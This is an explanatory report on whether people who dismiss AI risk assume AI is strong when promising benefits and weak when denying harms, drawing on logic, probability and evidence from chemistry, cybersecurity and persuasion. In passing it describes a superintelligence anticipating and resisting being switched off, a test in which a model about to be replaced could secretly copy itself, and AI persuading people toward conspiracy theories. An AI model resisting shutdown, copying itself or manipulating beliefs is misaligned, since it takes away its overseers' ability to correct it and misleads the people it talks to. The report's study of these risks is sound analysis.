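# Do dismissals of AI risk rest on inconsistent assumptions about AI capability?

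## What is the charge of inconsistency, and who has made it?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm, either because people use it as a weapon or because AI systems act against human interests. Scientists, executives and commentators disagree sharply about how large the risk is. Some think AI could end human life. Others have published arguments that AI risk, or one kind of it, deserves little or no concern. This report calls these arguments dismissals, whether or not they are good.

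Critics charge that some people who dismiss AI risk make inconsistent assumptions about what AI can do. In the simplest version of the charge, someone promises that AI will cure diseases and transform science, then calls fear of AI science fiction because AI is only software. The critic objects that this person treats AI as powerful when promising benefits and as feeble when dismissing risks. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, came close to doing both at once in remarks that Fortune (2023) reported. He said that AI may be the most powerful piece of technology ever invented, yet is still just a "technical development" that responds to prompts.

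Those two remarks conflict only if by "just" Andreessen means that AI cannot do very much. He could instead mean that AI has no aims of its own, however much it can do, which is compatible with the promise of great power. Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing these two readings.

### Concepts behind the charge

An AI system's capability is what it can do if directed or inclined to, and its propensity is what it tends to do, given the goals and habits it acquired in training. A locksmith is capable of entering most of the houses on a street but usually has no propensity to burgle them.

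AI does not need an inner life to be capable, as Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. Programs with no self-awareness already beat people at chess, Go and StarCraft, and he expected the same for anything else people think self-awareness is for. He cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. The submarine can cross the ocean whatever the answer. So saying that AI is only software, taken literally, doesn't settle how capable it can be.

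Every argument about AI has a capability assumption, stated or unstated, which is how capable AI must be for the argument to work. A promise that AI will cure all diseases assumes far more capability than a promise that it will help radiologists read scans. The charge of inconsistency compares the capability assumption behind an author's promises with the one behind the same author's reassurances.

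The harms also differ. Misuse is harm done by people using AI. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives the example of a doomsday cult member who asks an AI to design a lethal, fast-spreading virus and help release it. Loss of control is harm done by AI systems that pursue aims their operators did not intend and cannot correct. An argument about propensity may address one of these worries but not the other. If AI has no desires, it will not rebel, but the cultist could still use it if it follows instructions. Nielsen thinks many people find a rogue machine implausible and then mistakenly dismiss the risk of extinction altogether.

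Both harms grow with capability, and the debate is often about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all kinds of thinking. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so an event that killed a billion people might not qualify. An author can therefore reject claims of existential catastrophe and still accept that AI poses lesser dangers, as Andreessen does when he agrees that AI will help bad people do bad things.

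### Who has made it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is an early and widely read source of the charge. His 2019 piece *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* reviews colleagues' replies to worries about superintelligent AI. One reply, from the AI100 organisation's report on AI and life in 2030, was that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not even possible. Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He wrote that it was odd to treat the claim that superintelligence is possible as an attack on AI, and "odder to defend AI by saying that AI will never succeed".

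This accusation is looser than the simple version. Russell contrasted the long-term ambition of a research field with what some of its members say in its defence. He did not show that the AI100 panel had promised benefits that only superhuman AI could deliver. A researcher who builds diagnostic software can promise better diagnoses and doubt that superhuman AI will ever exist without contradicting herself. Russell's stronger complaint was that the report gave no argument or evidence that superhuman AI is impossible.

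Russell came closer to the charge of inconsistency when he answered Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and Oren Etzioni, then the head of the Allen Institute for AI. Both had objected that people who warn about AI overlook or oppose its benefits, such as safer cars and better diagnosis. Russell called the argument backwards for two reasons. First, if AI had no potential benefits, nobody would have a motive to research it, and there would be no danger of reaching human-level AI. Second, the benefits will not arrive unless people deal with the risks. He cited the precedent of nuclear power, an industry that in the two decades from 1991 added new capacity at about a tenth of its pace just before the Chernobyl accident.

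Russell's first reason is that benefits attract money and effort to AI research, research raises capability, and high capability brings danger. This argument doesn't require the AI that makes cars safer to be dangerous itself. An optimist can consistently accept that benefits attract research and that research raises capability, while expecting researchers to stop short of dangerous systems or learn to control them. Russell's reply therefore defeats the suggestion that benefits are evidence against risk, as he needed it to, but it does not show that anyone holds two incompatible views of AI.

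The same passage about defending AI appears in chapter 6 of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes at length. Alexander, who wrote the review, stressed how little Russell asked readers to grant. Russell assumed only that progress continues, that AI at some point becomes smarter than people, and that this might be worth worrying about. He did not assume a sudden leap in AI ability or any exotic technology.

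In 2023, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs made the charge against a single essay, Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), in notes he wrote in its margins. The essay opens by describing AI as a computer program like any other, then promises every child an infinitely patient and compassionate AI tutor, and later answers the fear of extinction by insisting that AI is code and wants nothing. Jacobs wrote that its account of what AI fundamentally is "shifts every couple of pages", and he called the whole essay a "bait-and-switch con". He predicted that Andreessen would never explain how AI could have every human virtue and no vice. He also brought up the chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his spouse for it, and guessed he would be told that it was only a language model processing text.

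Jacobs found the same unevenness in the essay's treatment of values. Andreessen uses "helpful" as though everyone knew what it meant, but when people who want limits on AI appeal to human values, he asks whose values they mean.

In these examples, AI's character changes much more than its ability. Patience, compassion, and wanting or not wanting to kill are all propensities. Of the qualities Andreessen gives the tutor, only "infinitely knowledgeable" plainly describes capability. A defender could answer that a program can produce patient and kind replies without wanting anything, much as a submarine crosses water without swimming. That explains how the tutor could be kind without being alive, but not why good tendencies should be certain and bad ones unthinkable. This part of Jacobs's complaint survives. It is serious, but it differs from the charge of assuming strong AI in one place and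 weak AI in another.

Among more recent writers, Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, comes closest to stating the charge in terms of capability. One sceptical reply he considers to his example of the cultist's request is that the AI adds nothing, since anyone could find the same information with a search engine. Nielsen grants that this was reasonable for early systems, but argues that drawing scattered literature together is much of what an outstanding scientist does, so an AI that gets better at science ought to get better at this problem too. In his view, people who think AI will never be very capable have no reason for concern, but those who expect it to resemble a team of brilliant scientific advisers have to "rely on guardrails built into the system, not any fundamental lack of capability".

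Nielsen sets out the structure of the charge but names nobody who holds inconsistent assumptions about AI capability. He attributes the disagreement among experts to sincere differences in their underlying assumptions, and rejects self-interest as too glib an explanation.

His choice depends on the linking premise that an AI able to deliver a given benefit could also do a given harm. The journalist Jerusalem Demsas (2026) raised a version of this premise in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* Introducing a podcast episode on AI and medicine, she asked whether people would want an AI "powerful enough to cure cancer" at all. If the premise is false for cancer because a narrow tool could cure it, a person can consistently promise the cure and dismiss the danger.

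Not everyone who promises medical miracles from AI is open to the charge. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote one essay proposing that AI could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. He followed it with another, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which sets out to map the risks of AI and begin a plan for defeating them. He may be wrong about both the benefits and the dangers, but he assumes very capable AI in each essay.

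### Three forms of the charge

These critics do not all allege the same fault, and the evidence that would prove one form of the charge would not prove another.

The simple version of the charge is that an author assumes AI will be strong enough to cure diseases when discussing benefits, but treats it as mere software when discussing harms. To support this charge, a critic needs to show that the same author makes both assumptions, and needs a premise linking the particular benefit to the particular harm. Jacobs finds both assumptions in a single author, and Nielsen provides the linking premise.

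An author who promises no benefits from AI can still be inconsistent by granting superintelligence for the sake of argument and then reasoning as if it were weak. Russell's example is the reply he thinks most common among AI researchers, that "we can always just switch it off". He answers that a superintelligent system will already have thought of that, and that people could no more switch it off than they could beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. His answer depends on the machine's propensities as well as its capability, since it assumes that the machine is pursuing an objective it would fail to achieve if it were off. A person who expects superintelligence to have no such objective can consistently believe that people could switch it off. The search-engine reply is a clearer case of inconsistency when someone offers it inside Nielsen's scenario, because Nielsen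 stipulates that the AI outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task.

In the remaining form of the charge, someone claims different levels of capability on different occasions, saying in one speech that AI is about to transform everything and in the next that it is glorified autocomplete. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes how easily AI companies fall under this suspicion. Many people, judging from their own experience, don't see why today's AI is supposed to transform their lives, and when the companies say that tomorrow's AI could be vastly more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it.

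This is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence for inconsistency. The two pitches that Axios compares are about systems from different dates, and both could be true. The question about racing may be a fair challenge to the companies' conduct, but a company can behave recklessly while holding a consistent view of what AI will be able to do. People also change their minds, and they often should when a technology moves this fast. A critic who relies on statements from different occasions has to show that the same person held both views at the same time about the same systems.

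Sceptics have also accused those who warn of AI risk of inconsistency. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Russell quotes and disputes, holds that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals set by humans would also understand the trouble it was causing people.

### Why it matters whether the charge is true

If two of an author's assumptions contradict each other, at least one is false, but we cannot tell which from the contradiction alone. The author can resolve it by promising less from AI, which means giving up claims such as cures for diseases but keeping the dismissal of risk. Or the author can keep the promise and find a reason for reassurance that does not depend on AI being weak. Nielsen describes the one he considers sceptics' best reply: governments and laboratories could control the equipment for making viruses, screen genetic sequences and use the police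 and intelligence services, all with superintelligent help. He doubts that institutions will adapt fast enough for this to work over the medium term. This disagreement is about institutions, and neither side has to assume that AI will be weak or strong.

Proving that a dismissal of AI risk is inconsistent removes one argument from the debate but doesn't change the size of the risk. Jacobs treated the two questions separately. He accused Andreessen of a con and of offering no rational answer to the claim that AI will kill everyone, but added that he himself saw no plausible scenario in which it would. Someone who consistently expects modest AI, with modest benefits and modest harms, avoids the charge but will still be wrong if AI turns out to be powerful.

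## When do two assumptions about AI capability contradict each other?

"AI will do great good" and "AI will not do great harm" can both be true, just as a surgeon may save hundreds of patients and never murder one, although she has the skill and instruments to do it. Anyone who promises a benefit from AI assumes that AI will be capable of providing it. But someone who denies a harm need not assume that AI will be incapable of it, because AI might also do no harm if it has no tendency to, or if people stop it. The two claims can contradict each other about capability only if the denial relies on AI being too weak to do the harm.

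### The linking premise

To turn a promise and a reassurance into a contradiction, a critic needs a premise that connects them. Take curing most cancers as the benefit and designing a pandemic virus as the harm:

1. By a certain date, AI will be able to deliver the benefit.
2. Any AI able to deliver the benefit would also be able to do the harm.
3. Therefore, by that date, AI will be able to do the harm.
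4. By that date, no AI will be able to do the harm.

Statement 3 follows from statements 1 and 2 and contradicts statement 4. Without statement 2, the linking premise, an author can assert the benefit and deny the harmful ability without contradiction.

Authors seldom state the linking premise, so the critic usually has to supply it, and the author can then reject it. If she sincerely rejects a true premise, she is mistaken about AI, but her beliefs are still consistent. The charge of inconsistency is justified only if she accepts the premise or has written something else that commits her to it.

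The linking premise also concerns one benefit and one harm at a time. That software can spot tumours on scans is no reason to think it can design viruses. But the AI in Nielsen's example of the doomsday cultist outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task, so it could do both.

Statements 3 and 4 conflict because they are about the same thing. Aristotle's principle of non-contradiction includes this condition. In the translation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction*, nothing can both have and lack a property "at the same time" and "in the same respect". Two claims about AI therefore contradict each other only if they concern the same systems, the same date and the same conditions of use, including who is using the system, which tools it can access and which safeguards are on.

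American judges have had to decide cases in which a person's statements seem contradictory but may assume different conditions. After Carolyn Cleveland had a stroke and lost her job, she applied for disability benefits, telling the Social Security Administration that she was unable to work. She also sued her former employer for discrimination, which required her to show that she could do the job. The lower courts ruled against her because of the apparent contradiction, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously revived her suit in *Cleveland v. Policy Management Systems Corp.* (1999). Both statements could be true, because she claimed that she could do the job with reasonable accommodations, such as extra time, and the Social Security Administration ignores accommodations when it decides who is disabled. A person's health can also change between one statement and the next.

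The justices still required Cleveland to give "a sufficient explanation" of the apparent conflict. Their ruling did not cover contradictions about plain facts, such as whether a traffic light was red or green. Similarly, an author who expects great benefits from AI but little danger has not necessarily contradicted herself, but readers can fairly ask her how the two views fit together.

### When the author is uncertain

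Few people are certain about either the benefits or the harms, so the argument needs a version for probabilities. Let B be the claim that AI can deliver the benefit and H the claim that AI can do the harm, both about the same systems, date and conditions. P(B) is the probability that an author gives to B. P(H|B) is the probability that she gives to H on the supposition that B is true. H can be true together with B or without it, so:

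P(H) = P(B) × P(H|B) + P(not B) × P(H|not B)

The last term cannot be less than zero, which leaves:

P(H) ≥ P(B) × P(H|B)

P(H|B), the probability that AI can do the harm if it can deliver the benefit, expresses the linking premise as a matter of degree. Suppose an author thinks P(B) is 0.8 and P(H|B) is 0.5. Then P(H) must be at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. It could be higher, because AI might be able to do the harm without ever being able to deliver the benefit. It cannot exceed 0.60, because the probability that AI cannot deliver the benefit is only 0.2.

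Suppose the author keeps her 0.8 for the benefit but puts P(H) at only 0.05. P(H|B) can then be at most 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625, or one in sixteen. She must therefore think the odds are at least fifteen to one that an AI able to deliver the benefit would be unable to do the harm. Her views contradict each other only if she also believes something that implies a higher P(H|B), but she should still give readers a reason for such a low figure.

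The less an author expects from AI, the easier the bound is to satisfy. The table shows this for an author who always puts the probability of the harmful ability at 0.05.

| Probability that AI can deliver the benefit | Highest probability she can give to the harmful ability, supposing AI can deliver the benefit |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 1 |

Someone who gives the benefit a probability of only 0.05 can fully accept the linking premise and still give the harmful ability the same probability. The bound constrains only people who are optimistic about what AI will achieve.

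This bound is part of the probabilistic version of modus ponens, the rule for inferring a conclusion from a premise and an "if-then" statement. *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens* (2017) extends the rule to cases where the premise is itself conditional. Many promises about AI have that form, such as a promise that AI will cure most cancers if investment continues. The simplest way to check such a promise is to estimate every probability under the same condition. An author cannot assume generous investment when estimating the benefit and a collapse in funding when estimating the harmful ability.

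"If" can also mean something weaker than it does in P(H|B). In elementary logic, "if B then H" is true whenever B is false, regardless of H. For that reading, *Belief Maintenance in Bayesian Networks* (2013) gives a lower bound on the probability of H, which is the probability of B plus the probability of "if B then H", minus 1. With 0.8 and 0.5, the bound is 0.30 instead of 0.40. P(H|B) is more useful for testing an author's views because it covers only the cases in which AI can deliver the benefit. Anyone who asks for these numbers in a questionnaire or forecast has to specify which reading they mean.

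H is the ability to do harm, which may never lead to actual harm. Suppose that P(H) is 0.40, and that if AI has the ability, there is a one in a hundred chance that someone or something uses it and gets past every defence. The probability of harm is then 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004. An author can expect AI to become powerful, accept a 40% chance that it will be able to do terrible things, and still put the chance of disaster below half a percent. Her one in a hundred figure may be badly wrong, but it doesn't conflict with her optimism.

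### How AI could bring the benefit without the harmful ability

A promise of benefit and a reassurance about risk are easiest to reconcile when the benefit and the harm require different abilities. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins could speed up drug research without being able to break into a bank's network. Its designers can expect a large benefit and still set P(H|B) near zero.

This reply fails where the benefit and the harm require the same skill. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave organisations that defend important software early access to the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity directly to its broader skill with code, since a model that can deeply understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its flaws. An author who promises that AI will find software flaws for defenders can't also say that AI is unable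 to find them for attackers. She could still argue that attackers need further abilities, such as getting into a network and staying there unnoticed, but she would have to explain why AI will lack them.

The promise and the reassurance may also be about different dates. Someone can hold without contradiction that AI cannot design a dangerous virus this year and that it will cure most cancers by 2045. But the reassurance holds only while AI remains too weak to design one. If she concludes that the risk will never deserve concern because AI will always be too weak, she is assuming that AI will still be too weak in 2045, which may contradict her prediction about cancer.

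An author can also have different kinds of system in mind, such as a tool that suggests drug molecules to chemists and an agent that acts on its own. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes how large that difference can be. A language model by itself produces text. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, software that feeds the model information and turns its output into actions. An agent that controls a keyboard and mouse could in principle do anything a remote worker does, and could cause harm quite directly.

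However, the same model can serve as a tool and as the core of an agent, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that economic incentives favour building agents. An author who relies on the difference between tools and agents therefore has to expect that people will either not build the agents or control them tightly. The difference is also a better answer to loss of control than to misuse, because a person can act on a model's text even if the model can only produce text.

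### How AI could have the harmful ability and do no harm

An author may concede that AI will be able to do the harm but argue that the harm is still unlikely. This doesn't change P(H), so her position no longer conflicts with the bound, and her argument depends on what happens after AI acquires the ability.

She might argue that AI will have the ability to do harm without the propensity. For example, a model might be able to design a poison but refuse every request for one. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how models behave under pressure, found that a model's general capability is "largely decoupled" from its safety propensity, and that smarter models are not inherently safer. So neither a critic nor an optimist can infer from a model's capability whether it will tend to do harm.

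The author therefore needs separate evidence about propensity, which is hard to get. In many tests, researchers describe a scene to a language model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that the answers show how an agent built on the same model would behave. In one of their examples, the test question states that the model's developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. An agent would have to work this out from an email about a new version, some lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young regard their evidence as preliminary and the matter as an open empirical question.

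Propensities can also depend on instructions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses system prompts, which are standing instructions to a model, to shift the model's behaviour along a scale from −3 to +3. A tendency that instructions can shift may be poor protection against someone who controls those instructions. An author who relies on a model's good behaviour has to explain whether she expects it to continue when people want the opposite.

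Restricted access is a more practical ground for reassurance. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic announced the public release of Fable 5, a version of its Mythos class of models, in June 2026. Safeguards in Fable 5 block some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Members of a restricted programme could upgrade to Mythos 5. Someone can consistently expect such models to find dangerous flaws for trusted defenders and the public to be unable to use them for attacks, because the conditions of use differ. This position depends on the safeguards holding and on nobody releasing an equally capable model without them.

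Stronger defences could also prevent the harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes models that can work on their own for hours or days. OpenAI expects these models to strengthen defence by helping to find and fix vulnerabilities faster, but also to introduce new risks. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, and the company offered up to $100 million in usage credits to give defenders a head start. An author might therefore accept that attackers will have powerful AI but expect defenders to fix the vulnerabilities first.

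This reply is consistent with grand promises about AI, because it depends on AI being powerful. Its weakness is that a defence against one harm may have no equivalent for another. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers over the internet, but it can't distribute a vaccine that way.

### Arguing in the alternative

An author who offers several reassurances that cannot all be true may still be consistent if she is arguing in the alternative. That means offering independent defences without asserting all their premises together. Lawyers do this routinely. *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)* of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party state as many separate claims or defences as it has, "regardless of consistency", and treats a pleading as sufficient if any one of its alternatives is sufficient.

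Suppose a man dies in a car crash and his widow doesn't know whether he was drunk. She might sue the other driver, claiming her husband was sober and careful, and in the alternative sue the bar that served him, claiming drink caused the crash. Her claims contradict each other, but she isn't lying, because she doesn't know which is true. The Eleventh Circuit (2016), a US federal appeals court, corrected a judge who had refused to let a plaintiff plead in the alternative. It quoted a legal treatise saying that inconsistency in pleadings "does not necessarily mean dishonesty", since a party may legitimately be in doubt.

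The rules also require whoever signs a pleading to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to have it, and that its denials are warranted or reasonably based on a lack of information. A party can therefore plead inconsistent alternatives only when it is really unsure of the facts.

Sigmund Freud told a joke about a man whose neighbour accuses him of returning a borrowed kettle with a hole in it. The man replies that he never borrowed the kettle, that it already had the hole when he borrowed it, and that he returned it undamaged. Any one of these defences would clear him, but they can't all be true, and he asserts all three as facts even though he knows whether he borrowed the kettle. A lawyer who didn't know what had happened could reasonably offer each defence as a possibility.

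An author can consistently argue that superintelligence will not arrive this century and that, if it does, people will be able to control it. If she puts the chance that it arrives at 0.3, and the chance that people lose control of it if it arrives at 0.1, the chance of losing control this century is 0.03. The 0.1 assumes that superintelligence exists, so she can't support it by pointing out how limited today's AI is. She should also consider that if superintelligence arrived sooner than she expected, people would have had less time to prepare, so 0.1 might be too low.

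Probabilities also show whether someone is offering two claims as alternatives or contradicting herself. "AI will stay too weak to do the harm" and "AI will be strong enough to do the harm but will have no wish to" cannot both be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. An author who gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 is consistent, and believes there is a 90% chance that one of them is true and the harm will not happen. If she gives each of them 0.8, she contradicts herself, because the total is 1.6. The man with the kettle contradicts himself even more, since he claims to be certain of all three of his defences.

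The probabilities of incompatible claims can't add up to more than 1, and this also applies to promises about AI. If an author gives a probability of 0.8 to AI being able to cure most cancers, she can't also give 0.6 to AI remaining too weak for anything of the kind. She can mention that weakness as a possibility, with a probability of up to 0.2, but she can't tell readers to count on both the weakness and the cure.

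### Five questions to ask of any text

A reader can look for a contradiction by asking these questions in order:

1. What benefit does the author assert, by what date and with how much confidence?
2. What ability would AI need in order to deliver that benefit?
3. What harm does the author deny?
4. On what ground does the author deny it?
5. Does that ground conflict with the ability that the author has already asserted?

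An author might predict that by 2040 AI will run whole research programmes and cure most cancers, yet dismiss the fear that AI will help someone design a pandemic virus. To run a research programme, AI would have to combine scattered findings, form new hypotheses and plan experiments. That answers the first three questions. Whether the two assumptions contradict each other then depends on why the author dismisses the fear.

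If the author writes that AI only rearranges what people have already written and can never discover anything, she contradicts herself, because her promised cure requires the ability she denies. The critic hardly needs a linking premise here. If she writes that the companies that make DNA will screen their orders, there is no conflict, and the critic should turn to how well screening works. If she writes that a cancer tool would know nothing about viruses, the answer to the second question matters most. Her reply would suit a narrow tool, but she has promised an AI that runs whole research programmes, so she needs to explain why its skill would stop at cancer. If she gives no reason for her dismissal, it lacks support, but a reader can't call it inconsistent because there is nothing to compare with the promise.

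## Would an AI able to deliver the promised benefits also be able to do great harm?

The answer depends on which benefit and which harm. An AI that can find flaws in software can almost certainly help exploit them, but it is far less certain that an AI able to cure cancer could also cause a pandemic. Critics of the dismissals can overstate the link between benefit and harm by choosing an easy task, such as proposing a poisonous molecule, and then writing as if an AI that can do it could kill thousands of people. Each field needs evidence of which skill the benefit and the harm share, and of what else the harm would require.

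### Chemistry and biology

Drug discovery companies use programs that propose molecules and score them, normally deducting points for predicted toxicity. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, reversed that part of the scoring so that the program searched for toxic molecules. It proposed 40,000 candidates in under six hours. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a survey of computational methods for finding cancer drugs, these included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the program predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers made and tested none of them. They published the result as a warning and withheld the operational detail.

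The experiment predates ChatGPT, but it still weakens a popular defence against the charge of inconsistency, which is that an author who promises new medicines has in mind only narrow tools that could never threaten anyone. The program in this experiment was about as narrow as AI gets, yet it could search for poisons, because poisons and medicines are both molecules and the program already had to predict toxicity in order to avoid it. Not all narrow tools carry this risk, since reversing the scoring of a program that spots tumours on scans would only make its diagnoses wrong.

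Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would still be difficult, however. The predictions may be wrong, and someone would have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance safely, and release it where it would hurt people, all without being caught. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an unreasonable spectre, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This aside points to a real weakness in the premise, because a longer list would help attackers little if they already know of more poisons than they can make.

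An example shows how much this gap can matter. Suppose an author gives a probability of 0.9 that an AI able to design medicines could also design poisons, but only 0.1 that an AI able to do both could guide an amateur through making and releasing a poison. Her probability that an AI able to design medicines has the whole harmful ability is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If she gives the benefit a probability of 0.8, she must give the harmful ability a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072. She can accept nearly everything the 2022 experiment found and still think such an attack unlikely.

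Her figure of 0.1 is the one most open to dispute, and language models could raise it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, warn that these models can give non-experts expert knowledge about deadly pathogens, while gene synthesis becomes cheaper and easier to obtain. An amateur using a program that only proposes molecules would get stuck at the first practical problem, but a model that answers questions might help them get past it.

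Developers have struggled to establish how much practical help their models give. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These precautions, like the later blocks on some biology requests in Fable 5, suggest that the companies don't want to assume the linking premise is false, but precautions taken under uncertainty are weak evidence that it is true.

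The premise therefore holds only partly in this field, and how far it holds depends on how much an author promises. If she expects AI only to suggest better drug candidates to chemists, she is committed to little more than the list of molecules. If she expects AI to take a medicine from first idea to finished product, including running the laboratory equipment, she has promised much of the practical skill that an amateur poisoner lacks.

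### Computer security

Defenders and attackers both have to start by finding a flaw, as Project Glasswing illustrated. A more recent example involves HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message or website is genuine). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a small version of the scheme, the expected amount of computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and no working system depended on HAWK.

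The person running the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how the AI agents should keep track of their ideas. The model supplied most of the expertise, which weakens the usual reassurance that an attacker would need rare expertise to misuse AI. The price would deter a casual attacker but not a criminal gang that expects to steal millions.

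Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026, a month before publishing it, and the designers withdrew the scheme. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) treats this as good news because the review process caught the flaw. That is right for HAWK, but the good outcome depended on who was running the model and on HAWK not yet being in use. A thief who used the same model to find a flaw in a scheme that banks relied on could have kept it secret. Anthropic itself asks how researchers should respond if a model finds a weakness with immediate real-world effects.

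The link extends to exploiting flaws as well as finding them. Anthropic had already reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own in almost every piece of software its researchers tried. The premise is therefore strong in cybersecurity.

### Persuasion

AI that can explain and persuade could correct false beliefs or spread them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both with the same model, so their study is an unusually direct test of whether an AI that can do good can also do harm. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against it.

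In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. When the model argued against a conspiracy theory, belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and when it argued for one, belief rose by 13.6 points. The difference in size between the two effects could have been due to chance. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place produced much the same result. Anyone who praises AI for talking people out of conspiracy theories therefore has to accept that it could also persuade people to believe them.

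In the same study, when Costello and colleagues instructed the model to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its power to debunk them hardly changed. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. A writer can cite these findings to argue that developers will contain the harm, but not to argue that AI is too weak to cause it.

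AI can now persuade people better than human experts can, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate a British policy proposal, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI shifted it 4.6 points more than they did.

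Most of AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and answered in under a second. When the researchers forced it to write short messages at human speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching vanished. Across the conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. This weakens the case that truth gives the helpful uses of AI a natural advantage.

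In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Raising money for a children's charity is beneficial, but it takes the same persuasive skill that a fraudster needs to raise money for a fake one.

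Evidence from outside these set-piece conversations shows much smaller effects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 points.

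Both studies found that AI can persuade people who take part in an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla add that chatbots can't force anyone to take part, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy. Part of the difference may be because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up and so had fewer chances to argue. But a real propagandist who wanted to stay hidden would face the same limit.

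Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections and found little. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those contacted replied, and between a tenth and a fifth of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters contacted, that is 1,700 replies and at most 340 long conversations. He also notes that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This second argument is weaker, because many things besides advertising affect elections, and the effect of AI-generated advertisements doesn't show how persuasive AI is in conversation.

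The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

So the linking premise is strong for changing the mind of someone who is willing to talk, and weak for secretly swaying a whole electorate. An optimist can therefore consistently expect AI tutors to succeed because students choose to use them, and covert propaganda to fail because nobody asks for it. The promise that chatbots will rid society of false beliefs is harder to hold consistently, because those chatbots also need people to listen, and what they teach may fade just as quickly.

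### What the benefit and the harm need besides AI

The best general argument against the linking premise is that AI provides only part of what a benefit or a harm requires. The other requirements differ, so AI could make one possible without the other.

| Field | What the benefit still needs | What the harm still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Laboratory work, clinical trials, approval by regulators | Laboratory work, materials, a means of release, secrecy |
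| Computer security | People to check the flaw, a repair that works, users who install it | A target that has not installed the repair, time to act before anyone notices |
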